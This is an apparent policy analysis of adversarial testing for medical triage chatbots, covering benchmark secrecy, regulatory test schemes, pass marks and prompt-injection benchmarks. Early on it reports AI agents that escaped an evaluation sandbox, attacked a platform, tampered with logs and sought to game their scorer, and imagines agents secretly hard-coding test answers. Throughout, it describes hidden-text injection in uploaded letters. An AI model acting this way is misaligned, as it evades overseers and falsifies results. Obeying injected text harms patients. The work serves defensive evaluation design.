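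METR disclosed both figures, so this was not a case of gaming. But a company free to choose its evaluator could have looked for one that preferred the second rule, without falsifying any results. European device makers already choose and pay their notified bodies. Publishing the scoring rule helps in this case because it lets readers see why two evaluators disagree and gives developers little to memorize.

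An AI system may also try to game a test when nobody has asked it to. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which introduces the joint findings of METR and Redwood Research, says the agents also tried to tamper with logs and get the scorer to accept cheats.

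The investigators reconstructed this from the agents' transcripts and messages, though some of the transcripts were false. Angulo and colleagues caution that this was a single incident, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, and that it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs. They also distinguish learning the answers from manipulating the scorer, because isolating a system from the answers doesn't fix a scorer that accepts bad answers.

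The maker of a triage chatbot could ask AI agents to reduce its failure rate on the 400 cases, and the agents could add a list of the expected answers to the product without telling the maker. The maker could then sign a false declaration in good faith. This is a more realistic danger than the chatbot searching for its grader, which is unlikely when it answers one patient at a time. If the scoring code were published, the agents would not need to break in to read it, but they would also see any flaws they could exploit. The maker's best protection is probably to have people review the changes and to test the finished product on cases the agents never saw.

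### Falsified laboratory data

Device makers often pay outside laboratories to run their tests. In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), the FDA warned that a growing number of these laboratories were fabricating data or copying it from other companies' submissions. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would reject all study data from two laboratories in China until they fixed the problems. It has since added a third, according to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*. That notice also tells manufacturers to verify outside safety, performance and cybersecurity tests before submitting them. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates the notice to June 25, 2026.

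The FDA set out its evidence against the third laboratory in a letter of June 12, 2026. The same guinea pig weights, both before and after treatment, appeared in several reports on different devices tested on different dates, sometimes with the same identification numbers. The records of seven muscle implantation studies, covering 84 rabbits and 560 implantation sites, showed no abnormal observations. Some handwritten records were identical across studies. The laboratory blamed poor training, similar growing conditions and an unclear international standard for scoring tissue samples. The FDA rejected these explanations and concluded that the laboratory had copied results or created false or otherwise invalid data.

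The letter doesn't say that any manufacturer chose the laboratory because it was lenient or dishonest. The FDA accepts that a company may struggle to recognize data copied from someone else's confidential submission, but expects it to notice obviously improbable results. The FDA also warns that using a laboratory accredited under its ASCA program doesn't replace the manufacturer's own check.

The test methods were public, which seems to have neither caused nor prevented the fraud. Confidential results made it harder to detect, because only the FDA had enough reports to compare. If the laboratories had been required to publish their raw data, a competitor or a graduate student might have found the duplicated guinea pigs years earlier.

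Benchmark results are even easier to invent than animal weights, since a laboratory could type 400 plausible answers into a spreadsheet in an afternoon. But they are also much easier to check, because a reviewer with access to the chatbot and an open set of cases can rerun the whole test, while nobody can weigh those guinea pigs again. The answers will vary a little between runs, but not enough to turn an honestly reported 1% failure rate into 15%.

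### The argument over public items

Two of the best reasons to publish a test's items are that others can rerun the test and find mistakes in it. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that all twelve of their models missed 107 of 3,076 public medical questions. They then looked for patterns in the questions on which at least eight models gave the same answer that was marked wrong. Models can share a misconception, but such agreement is also an easy way to find questions whose official answer may be wrong. If eight of twelve chatbots rated one of the 400 triage cases as less urgent than the clinicians did, someone should reread the case.

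Outsiders can also build on published results. Xiao and Cheng analyzed another group's released answers to individual questions on a laptop, without running any models. By contrast, the official test answers for MedMCQA are secret, so Nananukul and Kejriwal had to use a separate set of questions with public answers.

There are also strong arguments against making test items public, especially when the items are attacks rather than exam questions, because attackers can read them as easily as developers can. A published letter that misleads one chatbot may work on another whose maker hasn't fixed the problem, and attackers can tell from the full list which tricks manufacturers have probably already blocked.

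Most of these drawbacks come from publishing the test items. A standards body could instead publish the test method, the scoring rules and each product's results by type of attack, which would give developers much less to memorize. Those results would have helped in most of the cases above, including the private variants on Chatbot Arena.

But keeping the items secret makes errors in them harder to find and more damaging. Clinicians disagree about urgency often enough that a few of the 400 answers are probably wrong. If the items were secret, a manufacturer whose chatbot failed because of one of those answers could not show that the test was at fault.

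## Testing schemes that publish the method and withhold the items

Several public bodies already have tests or rules that let anyone read the procedure but keep the items from developers. The schemes below test scans, faces or encryption, not whether a chatbot obeys hidden text in a letter. But a benchmark of misleading letters would face the same problems of storing items, reporting scores and replacing leaked ones.

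### The FDA's conditions for reusing test data

The simplest arrangement leaves the items with the manufacturer. The FDA set out conditions for this in guidance from 2012, revised in 2022, on computer-assisted detection, which is software that marks suspicious areas on scans for a clinician to examine. The agency discourages manufacturers from testing new versions on old scans, since the software can become tuned to them, but it will consider reuse if the manufacturer:

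- draws each test set at random from a larger database that grows over time
- retires scans made with outdated equipment or methods
- puts a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case
- gives everyone outside its regulatory assessment team, especially the software's developers, only summary results
- logs who used the data, under what test conditions and with what result

The audit trail should also cover results the company never reported to the FDA. That would show whether the company had tested many variants and published only the best score, provided the trail is complete and accurate.

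The manufacturer should also report results separately for reused and new cases. Suppose the software finds 95% of tumors in 200 reused scans and 85% in 100 new ones. The margin of error on that 10-point gap is under 8 points, so it is reasonable to suspect tuning. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) adds that each study of how well radiologists perform with the software should use new readers, since people can also become tuned to a test set.

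These conditions are recommendations, and they don't cover software that diagnoses or triages. They may also become less effective. The American College of Radiology describes an option that would let a company with one cleared product of this general kind launch similar ones without a 510(k) submission. The company would still have to validate them, but the FDA would not review the testing before the products went on sale.

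### The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a publicly funded US project led by two radiology societies and a medical physics association. It releases about 80% of its images for anyone to train on and keeps about 20% for testing. Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2023) describe the split in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*. MIDRC sorts each batch of patients into groups that share a clinic, scan type, COVID-19 status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity, then divides each group at random. All of a patient's images go to the same side, so no model can be trained on one scan of a patient and tested on another.

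In 2,000 simulated splits of 5,000 patients, this method usually matched the two sides better than plain random division, but it didn't help with very small groups. Only 17 of the 5,000 patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, so the hidden side would get three or four, far too few to estimate a separate failure rate for that group.

Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* outlines how a developer uses the hidden images. The developer finalizes an algorithm for a particular task and population and sends MIDRC a request. MIDRC advises on the test, runs the algorithm in an isolated computing environment, and reports the result to the developer and the FDA. If the FDA gets every report, a company can't withhold a bad one. By February 2025, MIDRC had taken in 567,397 imaging studies and released 189,997, with the rest still in processing.

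A developer can ask for another test after improving the algorithm, and the samples will eventually overlap. If $T$ tests each draw $n$ cases from a collection of $N$, each case appears in $Tn/N$ tests on average. With 20,000 hidden cases and 1,000 per test, each case will have appeared twice on average after 40 tests.

MIDRC handles items differently in its public competitions. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 2023 in which developers wrote software to grade the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They submitted it in containers, packages that hold everything a program needs to run, and the organizers ran it on 814 unseen X-rays. Each participant could enter three algorithms and saw no test scores until the end. The best of nine algorithms had an agreement of 0.885 with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect. Radiologists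 agreed with one another less, at 0.68 to 0.74, but the reference combined three radiologists' grades, which evens out individual differences.

MIDRC withholds competition cases only until the competition ends. Publishing them afterward is a sensible way to retire items, because outsiders can then look for wrong answers without helping anyone cheat on that test.

### China's national testing institute

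China's National Institutes for Food and Drug Control builds test sets itself. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes one for software that detects diabetic eye disease, with 6,327 photographs of the retina from 11 hospitals in 10 provinces. The institute kept the photographs on a local network with restricted access, on servers separate from the products under test, and the labeling software could not export images. Of the 47 ophthalmologists who took an entrance exam for the labeling work, 15 passed.

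The institute then tested five algorithms from different developers. Their accuracy in deciding which patients needed referral ranged from 77% to 88%. They identified only 64% to 75% of moderate cases as needing referral, compared with an average of more than 95% of severe cases. Separate private tests on different sets of photographs could hardly have shown that all five shared this weakness. Developers can also use the breakdown by severity to identify what to fix without seeing any of the test photographs.

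None of the photographs was an attack. China's guideline for AI devices calls for a report on stress and adversarial tests only "if applicable", according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026).

### NIST's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software since 2000. A developer sends NIST a compiled program that follows a published interface. NIST runs the program on its own computers against government photographs that developers never see, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. Entry is free, but a developer can submit a new algorithm to the main ongoing test only about once every four months. NIST publishes detailed error rates under the developer's name and sets no pass mark.

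The scheme has produced findings that vendors had little reason to publish. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one matching, many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some demographic groups as in others.

Similarly, NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* (2024) requires participants to submit containers that run on an isolated computer without outside cloud services. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2018) describes the general approach as bringing algorithms to the data, so that developers need not see the test items their algorithms run on.

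### NIST's validation of cryptography

NIST also checks whether products implement encryption correctly, using new items for every test. A laboratory's software sends NIST's server a list of the algorithms and options that the product supports. The server generates random inputs for these, the product computes its answers, and the server compares them with the correct ones. Some tests run in long chains, where each output feeds into the next input, so one early mistake makes the final answer wrong. NIST lists the products that pass.

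The generator's code is public, and developers can practice on a separate server as often as they like. Such practice does no harm here, because a program that gives the right answer for any random input has to perform the encryption correctly. But a chatbot maker with unlimited practice letters could end up with a product that resists only letters from the generator it practiced on.

Software can also be correct without being secure. In 2017 researchers found that a widely used software library for security chips produced encryption keys that attackers could break, although some products containing it had security certificates from government bodies, including NIST. The library's arithmetic was correct, but it generated its secret numbers in a predictable way that the tests did not cover.

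### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Secrecy | Cost and access for small firms | Reproducibility | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reuse conditions | The manufacturer holds the items and hides them from its developers | Each company pays for its own cases, which favors large ones | Outsiders can't repeat the test | A growing database and limits on reuse |
| MIDRC | A public project holds the items | Small firms can use a shared collection | MIDRC can repeat a test; outsiders can apply the method to the open images | New batches of patients |
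| China's institute | A public institute holds the items | The institute collects and labels the images | The institute can repeat a test | New images need new specialist labeling |
| NIST face recognition | NIST holds the items | Free entry | NIST can rerun old programs on the same photographs | The same photographs can serve for years |
| NIST cryptography | Nobody sees the official items before the test | Practice is free; the official test goes through an accredited laboratory | Anyone can run the generator | New items for every test |

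Small companies gain the most when someone else pays for the test set. Complear, a company whose slides are on the FDA's website, argues that shared testing facilities let developers meet rigorous standards regardless of their resources. The maker of a triage chatbot could probably afford to write 400 letters, but hiding them from its own developers would be much harder, particularly if it has only a few employees.

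### Why attacks age faster than scans

A chest X-ray from 2020 is still a reasonable test in 2026 if hospitals use similar machines, because lungs don't change in response to the software. Adversarial tests go out of date sooner because attackers change their methods and AI companies train their models to resist known attacks. A chatbot's failure rate on last year's letters might fall from 12% to 1% while a new technique still works 12% of the time.

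Leaks also do more damage than they would in a hidden set of X-rays, where each leaked image teaches a developer about only one patient. A developer who sees one misleading letter learns the trick and may be able to block every other letter that uses it. If the 400 cases use 20 techniques, 20 leaked letters could expose the whole benchmark.

Suppose each technique has a 10% chance per month of becoming widely known. About 53% would still not be widely known after six months, and about 28% after a year. The 10% rate is invented, but at any similar rate, a retirement schedule designed for scanners would be far too slow.

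### Making new attacks equally difficult

Frequently replacing the letters means that batches have to be equally difficult, because every chatbot will probably fail some attacks and a harder batch would lower its score. NIST doesn't have this problem with encryption, since a correct implementation gets every cryptographic case right and differences in difficulty hardly matter.

A generator of attack letters would first need a fixed recipe, giving the share of each technique, medical condition and type of document. Clinicians would have to confirm the right level of urgency for each patient, since no server can calculate it. The tester would then run the old and new batches on the same set of reference chatbots. Exam boards compare different versions of an exam in a similar way, often with a model like

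$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_i-r_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that attack $i$ succeeds against chatbot $j$, $a_i$ is the attack's strength and $r_j$ is the chatbot's resistance. Because the reference chatbots stay the same, their resistance links the two batches, and the tester can replace letters until both batches have a similar spread of strengths.

Under the model, an attack that is stronger against one chatbot is stronger against all of them, which is often false. Hidden text in a photograph may work against a chatbot that filters only PDFs but be useless against one that doesn't accept photographs. The tester would therefore need several quite different reference chatbots and a separate comparison for each technique. It would also need to store the chatbots, which rules out those available only as online services, because their owners can change or withdraw them.

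Proving that two batches are equivalent takes many cases. If a reference chatbot failed exactly 3% of both batches, with 400 independent cases in each, the 90% confidence interval usual in equivalence tests would still allow a true difference of about 2 percentage points either way. If the limit on failures were 2%, that uncertainty would be as large as the limit itself. Narrowing it to 1 point either way would take about 1,600 cases per batch, and more if many letters share a template.

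Even then, the tester would have shown only that the batches were equally hard for the reference chatbots. One batch might still be much easier for a product with a new kind of defense.

### Leaks, secret mistakes and custody

Critics of hidden tests worry that developers can learn the items through repeated submissions. The schemes respond by limiting submissions and feedback, and the noisy scoring methods described earlier could add protection. If a test has 400 yes-or-no cases and reports only the number of errors, each score has 401 possible values, so a developer would need at least 47 submissions to be sure of working out every answer. At one submission every four months, that would take more than 15 years. But a company that needs to get from 3% to 2% has to learn only a few answers, and a breakdown by technique would reveal more than the total, so fresh items are the better protection.

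Secrecy also makes wrong labels hard to contest. In the Chinese eye test, the final label for about 27% of the photographs matched a minority opinion from the first round of grading. The senior specialists may well have been right, but developers couldn't check. MIDRC's *Sharable curated, diverse medical images at scale* says that its procedures and data models are public, so outsiders can criticize its methods but not its label for a particular hidden case. Releasing retired items, as MIDRC's competitions allow, addresses the problem more fully, but it comes too late for a company that failed because of a wrong label, unless the tester corrects old scores.

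Somebody also has to pay for storage, security and expert labeling for as long as the test exists. Kinahan presents MIDRC's testing service as a way to help sustain the project. The project still seems to depend on public support, and in May 2026 the US National Institutes of Health was looking for organizations able to help run it, according to G2Xchange's *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026). Misleading letters would be cheaper to collect than scans, because clinicians can invent the patients, but the tester would have to replace the letters much more often.

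The developer also has source code to protect. It can submit the product as a compiled program or container without handing over that code, and the tester can run the product on an isolated computer to stop it from sending the test items back to the developer. This works well for an image classifier. The triage chatbot can't run on an isolated computer, because its licensed model is on the AI company's servers and the AI company is unlikely to hand over a copy. The tester would have to send all 400 letters to the AI company, the company most able to train on them. A contract could forbid the AI company to keep the letters, but the tester couldn't easily check, and would be safer using each letter in only one test.

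## What an acceptable adversarial evaluation would contain

The FDA has not said what an adversarial evaluation of a generative AI device should contain, so the maker of the triage chatbot would have to design one and justify it. The table describes a package that a reviewer could reasonably accept. All figures for the chatbot, here and below, are illustrative.

| Item | What the manufacturer submits | What could support it |
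|---|---|---|
| Context of use | English-speaking US adults who type symptoms and may upload documents; no clinician sees the advice first | The manufacturer's own argument |
| Configuration | Model version, instructions, filters, reference material and settings, all as sold | The manufacturer's own argument |
| Threat model | Who attacks, with what access, how many attempts and what aim | The manufacturer's own argument |
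| Attack families | 20 families, with a list of omissions and the reasons | A declaration of conformity, if a recognized standard sets a minimum list |
| Fixed shared part | 2,000 cases from an independent body, 750 of them emergencies | A qualified test tool |
| Adaptive part | Three weeks of attacks by outside testers | A declaration for the procedure; the manufacturer's own argument for the findings |
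| Grading | A comparison with the level of urgency chosen by a panel of clinicians | The same qualified tool |
| Sample size | Enough cases to put the upper confidence bound below each limit | A declaration, if the standard sets the statistical rule |
| Acceptance criterion | Separate limits for missed emergencies, other unsafe advice and needless refusals | The manufacturer's own argument, until a standard sets limits for triage chatbots |
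| Record of attempts | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | A declaration |
| Expiry date | Six months after the test | The qualified tool's terms of use |
| Retesting | A list of changes that trigger a new test | The manufacturer's own argument, in a change control plan |

The last column assumes a consensus standard on adversarial testing and a qualified set of triage cases. Neither exists yet, so for now the manufacturer has to justify every row.

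### The product and its attackers

The context of use should be narrow enough for the evidence to cover all of it. If the maker later wants to offer the chatbot to parents of young children, the evaluation will need new test cases, because a feverish baby needs different advice from a feverish adult.

The configuration matters because a safeguard can make a product worse. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in medicine, examines 56 cases in which adding defenses to Llama 3.1 8B backfired. In 14 of them, a filter that rewrote the user's message removed the clinical details but left the attack, and the model gave a harmful answer where it had answered safely without the defenses. In the other 42, the defenses made the model refuse ordinary or borderline questions.

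The record should also include small settings, such as the limit on reply length. When Sadanandan and Behzadan tested models on chest X-rays, they cut off replies at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. A product that allows longer replies might give an important warning or a dangerous recommendation after that point.

The threat model for the chatbot has two attackers. One plants text in letters, gets a single attempt per patient, and might reach thousands of patients through a clinic's template. The other is a patient who wants faster care and will try up to 50 wordings. The maker should also list the attackers it leaves out, such as someone who controls the patient's phone and can alter the reply on the screen regardless of what the chatbot does.

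### Coverage and the two kinds of test

The maker can report coverage as the number of cases it ran for each combination of attack family, file type and correct level of urgency. It can't report a share of all possible inputs to the chatbot, because those are effectively unlimited. Twenty attack families, three file types and four urgency levels make 240 combinations, so 2,000 cases would average about 8 per combination. A reviewer should look first for combinations with no cases.

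A benchmark's total size can be a poor guide to what it tests. MPIB, for example, has 9,697 items, but only 1,226 are attacks. Of the 644 attacks in the user's own message, 600 concern emergency triage, but none of the 582 attacks in documents do. The maker of the triage chatbot could therefore run the whole benchmark without testing whether a letter containing an attack changes the chatbot's advice in an emergency.

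The evaluation should include separate cases in which patients push back. *MedPRESS* has 600 items in English, each with five prewritten messages that press a model increasingly hard to accept a false or unsafe health belief. Because the messages are fixed, every product receives the same ones, though some may not fit the product's earlier replies. The product's maker would still have to write cases about patients who exaggerate to be seen sooner.

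An independent body would run the fixed cases and keep the current batch secret. Outside testers would then attack the finished chatbot however they liked. Whenever an attack worked on one patient, they would repeat it on 100 fresh emergency cases to show the reviewer how often it worked. The lack of such a rate is one of the main weaknesses of penetration test reports, and measuring it takes very little extra work once the testers have the attack.

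### Grading

Most of the difficulty is in the panel's answers, because comparing the chatbot's advice with them is easy. Two raters checked all 969 items in MPIB's test set for questions with no clear answer. Both judged 17 items faulty (1.8%), and at least one objected to 58 (6.0%). If the limit on missed emergencies is below 1%, even the lower figure is too high. The maker should therefore set a rule for removing faulty cases before the test, and clinicians should apply it by rereading every case the chatbot fails and a sample of those it passes.

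The rules must also cover failures of the grader. MPIB's AI grader returned no usable verdict for 27% of the replies to attacks, and Lee and colleagues counted those replies as harmful. That choice is cautious, but it can greatly change the reported harm rate. For Meditron 7B, a small medical model, they report harm rates under direct attack of 98.5%, 87.5% and 10.4% in different tables. All three fit the same 67 replies: 7 harmful, 1 not harmful and 59 without a verdict. Changing the grader also had a large effect on results for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Its harm rate was 63% under one grader, 1.5% under a second and zero under a third.

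If the chatbot also explains its advice in free text, people have to check some of the automated grades. When reviewers did this for Feier and colleagues, most of their corrections concerned safety-critical topics such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. For a triage product, checking only a random sample would therefore save time at the risk of missing the grading errors that matter most.

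### From risk analysis to a pass mark

ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chatbot makers also lack official advice on applying it, because guidance from ISO (2026) on using the standard for machine learning excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The British edition, BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, covers bias, cybersecurity and model drift. Chatbot makers face these problems too, so they could borrow from the guidance but not rely on it.

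The usual calculation of risk needs the frequency of attacks, which nobody can estimate. The maker can avoid this by assuming that the attack has already happened and asking how much harm it would tolerate then. The limit on failures is

$$L=\frac{T}{h},$$

where $T$ is the highest tolerable share of sessions that end in harm and $h$ is the chance that a failure leads to harm, after any safeguards outside the chatbot.

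Tamponi and colleagues recommend measuring performance under normal conditions, then deciding how far it may fall, with a smaller drop allowed where the risks are higher. Suppose the maker has already justified a rate of serious harm of 1 in 1,000 for honest patients with emergencies. It could require that an attack add at most another 1 in 1,000, so $T$ is 0.1%. If one in four patients who are wrongly told they can wait suffers serious harm, the limit on missed emergencies is 0.1% divided by 25%, or 0.4%.

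The table applies the calculation to three failures. It uses MPIB's severity scale, which runs from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic) and draws on systems that clinicians use to grade side effects and medication errors. The last column gives the number of independent cases the chatbot must pass, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

| Failure | Severity | Safeguard outside the chatbot | Tolerated harm ($T$) | Chance of harm ($h$) | Limit ($L$) | Clean cases |
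|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency under attack | 4 | None the maker can count on | 0.1% of attacked emergency sessions | 25% | 0.4% | 748 |
| Other unsafe advice under attack | 3 | A message the next day asking about new symptoms | 0.5% of attacked sessions | 10% | 5% | 59 |
| Needless refusal of a genuine letter | 2 | Transfer to a nurse by phone | 0.01% of sessions with a genuine letter | 0.5% | 2% | 149 |

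Needless refusals are the least severe failure, but they have the strictest $T$ because they can affect everyone who uploads a letter, not just the victims of an attack. Without the nurse, more refused patients would come to harm, and the limit would have to be much lower. Advice that is too urgent needs its own row because it harms other patients, who wait longer for an ambulance.

The 400 cases in the example are too few to show that the chatbot meets the limit on missed emergencies, even if all 400 were emergencies. Showing that takes at least 748 emergencies with none missed. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 0.2%, half the limit, would still miss at least one of the 748 about 78% of the time. Its maker should plan a larger test that allows a few misses, and set the number allowed in advance.

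A clean result would also support the limit only for the attack families tested. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, 748 letters from 20 families provide as much evidence about similar, untested families as about 90 independent letters would. The upper bound for those families is then about 3.3%, far above the limit.

A design change can do more than testing to protect against hidden text. The maker could have the chatbot judge each patient twice, once from the typed symptoms alone and once with the documents, and always give the more urgent answer. Text in a document could then never make the advice less urgent than the chatbot's answer from the typed symptoms alone. If the chatbot recognizes 95% of emergencies from typed symptoms, hidden text can't make it miss more than 5%, even if the attack always works. This 5% maximum is well above the 0.4% limit, but it applies even to attacks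 that nobody has invented yet, and the maker can estimate it from ordinary patients. The drawback is that patients who want faster care could get it by uploading an alarming letter.

Under this design, if the typed symptoms catch 95% of emergencies, the part that reads documents could fail in 8% of attacks and the finished chatbot might still miss only 0.4% of emergencies. A maker that tested the finished chatbot against the 8% limit would therefore count the safeguard twice. Testing only the part that reads documents against that limit would need 36 cases without a failure, but the 0.4% figure is valid only if the two judgments fail independently. They probably don't, because a hostile letter does the most damage when the patient's own description sounds mild.

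The adaptive part can't have the same pass mark as the fixed part. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 12 language model defenses they examined, so a 0.4% limit against determined experts would probably keep every such chatbot off the market. A more realistic criterion is that the testers find no way for an outsider to exceed the limit with an attack built in a few days. For harder attacks, the maker would base its case on the 5% ceiling and the effort the attack requires.

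$T$ and $h$ are the weakest numbers in this derivation because they depend on judgment and on what patients do with bad advice. If half of the patients with missed emergencies came to serious harm instead of a quarter, the limit would fall to 0.2% and the required number of clean cases would double. A reviewer should spend at least as much time on the source of these two numbers as on the benchmark score.

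### Attempts, expiry and retesting

The maker would register its test plan with the independent body before the first run, and the body would log the product version, batch, date and result of every run. A submission that reported a pass on the ninth attempt might still be acceptable, but the reviewer would ask what had changed since the eighth.

The results would expire after six months because, at the monthly rate assumed earlier, nearly half of the secret techniques would be widely known by then. The chatbot could stay on the market after the results expired, but its maker would rerun the test with a fresh batch of techniques and tell the FDA if the result exceeded a limit.

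Changes such as a new model version, filter, file type or patient group should trigger an earlier test. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA also suggests periodic retesting because patient populations and data can shift even if the maker changes nothing. According to Covington, the agency has also asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect updates to a licensed model. One such control would send the chatbot the same 50 letters every night and compare its answers with last week's. An open benchmark would work well for this because the maker is looking for any change in behavior, so it matters little whether the model has already seen the letters.

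### Three published benchmarks

MPIB is the closest published benchmark to what the triage chatbot needs. *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse harmful medical requests, including ones disguised as fiction or reworded to sound innocent. VSF-Med covers models that interpret chest X-rays.

| | MPIB | CARES | VSF-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Evaluating prompt injection in medical models; not for clinical advice | Evaluating medical models' safety and resistance to disguised requests | Scoring the vulnerability of medical image models |
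| Version and access | Version 1.2; public code, and data after an automatically approved request | Data on Hugging Face; code through an anonymous review link | Public code that regenerates the cases from a chest X-ray collection |
| Who is behind it | Three researchers in Seoul | Six researchers at US universities | Two researchers at the University of New Haven |
| What it scores | Severity of clinical harm | Whether the model accepts, hedges or refuses | Eight kinds of vulnerability |
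| Check on grading | Two physicians scored 300 replies and mostly agreed with each other | The researchers checked 200 verdicts and agreed with 196 | Two AI graders, with manual spot checks |
| Pass mark | None | None | Four risk tiers with no link to patient outcomes |
| Main additions for regulatory use | Hostile documents in triage cases, unfamiliar attack families, and a grader calibrated against physicians | Clinically correct answers and attacks in documents | Failures in clinical terms and grading by radiologists |

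MPIB keeps all variants of a question in the same set, either training or test, which limits one kind of leakage. But every attack family appears in both sets, so a manufacturer that used the public training set would have trained its model on every family in the test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that their physicians' agreement doesn't show that the AI grader is accurate. With a narrower context of use and the additions in the table, MPIB could become a plausible candidate for qualification.

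CARES is less useful for triage because it gives full marks for accepting a harmless request, whatever the answer says. A chatbot that recommended bed rest for crushing chest pain would score perfectly on that item. But CARES also penalizes refusing harmless requests, which is worth copying. Chen and colleagues also trained a detector on half of the prompts and used its warnings to improve most models' scores on the other half. Both halves contain the same three disguises, so the improvement may not carry over to prompts disguised in other ways.

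VSF-Med's best feature is that others can repeat it. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ran 2,000 cases on two computer systems, the total scores differed on average by less than 0.1 points out of 32. A maker of X-ray software could use the code to look for weaknesses, but would have to replace the scoring to make any claim about missed diagnoses.

All three would need an organization that commits to correcting and replacing the cases for years, and a license that lets companies use them for commercial testing, including any rights in the underlying data. *MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hallucination in medical image models, is a good example of version control. It is on PhysioNet, a repository for medical data, with a version number, a publication date and a permanent identifier, and only users with credentials can get the files. Precise identification matters because an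 unrelated 2024 benchmark of medical image models is also called CARES.

### The cost to small manufacturers

Computing is a minor expense. The main MPIB experiments tested 13 models with five defense settings each and took about 800 hours on graphics processors, or roughly 12 hours per combination. Eniolade's automated audits were also cheap, but he notes that most clinical teams lack the statistical expertise, software or time for security audits.

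People's time costs far more. If three clinicians each spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 cases, at $150 an hour, their time costs $150,000. Two outside testers working for three weeks at $2,000 a day each would cost another $60,000. A large device company could absorb the total of $210,000, but a startup with five employees might not be able to.

Sharing the cases among ten manufacturers would cut the cost of that part to $15,000 each, which is perhaps the strongest practical argument for a common benchmark. The saving shrinks if the cases have to be new every six months, and the adaptive part is hard to share because it targets one product. Regulators could reduce the cost of the adaptive part by matching the amount of testing to the risk, so that a chatbot without document uploads needs only a few days of outside testing. Small companies could also rerun just the fixed part after minor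 updates. Exempting them altogether would be a mistake, since patients can't tell whether a small company made their chatbot.

### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed

A detailed test report would also help attackers. If it showed that hidden text worked 40% of the time in photographs and almost never in PDFs, attackers would know to use photographs. The FDA could receive the full report in confidence, while the public saw only the attack families, the limits and whether the chatbot met them. The chatbot's maker would publish the detailed results after fixing the problem.

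Keeping part of an open benchmark secret is difficult. MPIB omits the hostile passages from its document attacks, but the file that restores them is in the same repository, and anyone who fills in the access form gets both the attacks and the file. The form may record who requested access, but it won't stop an attacker.

Keeping a weakness secret until the maker has fixed it works well for ordinary software, where a fix usually exists. A weakness in a language model may have no complete fix, so the maker could keep it secret indefinitely. A deadline of, say, 90 days for publishing the weakness would prevent that, but the maker should also have to protect patients by then. If the chatbot still obeyed text in photographs on day 90, the maker would have to stop accepting photographs. The maker should tell the AI company much sooner, because other products built on the same model may have the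 same weakness.

A duty to disclose weaknesses could discourage manufacturers from looking for them, but less so if regulators required the same tests of every triage chatbot.
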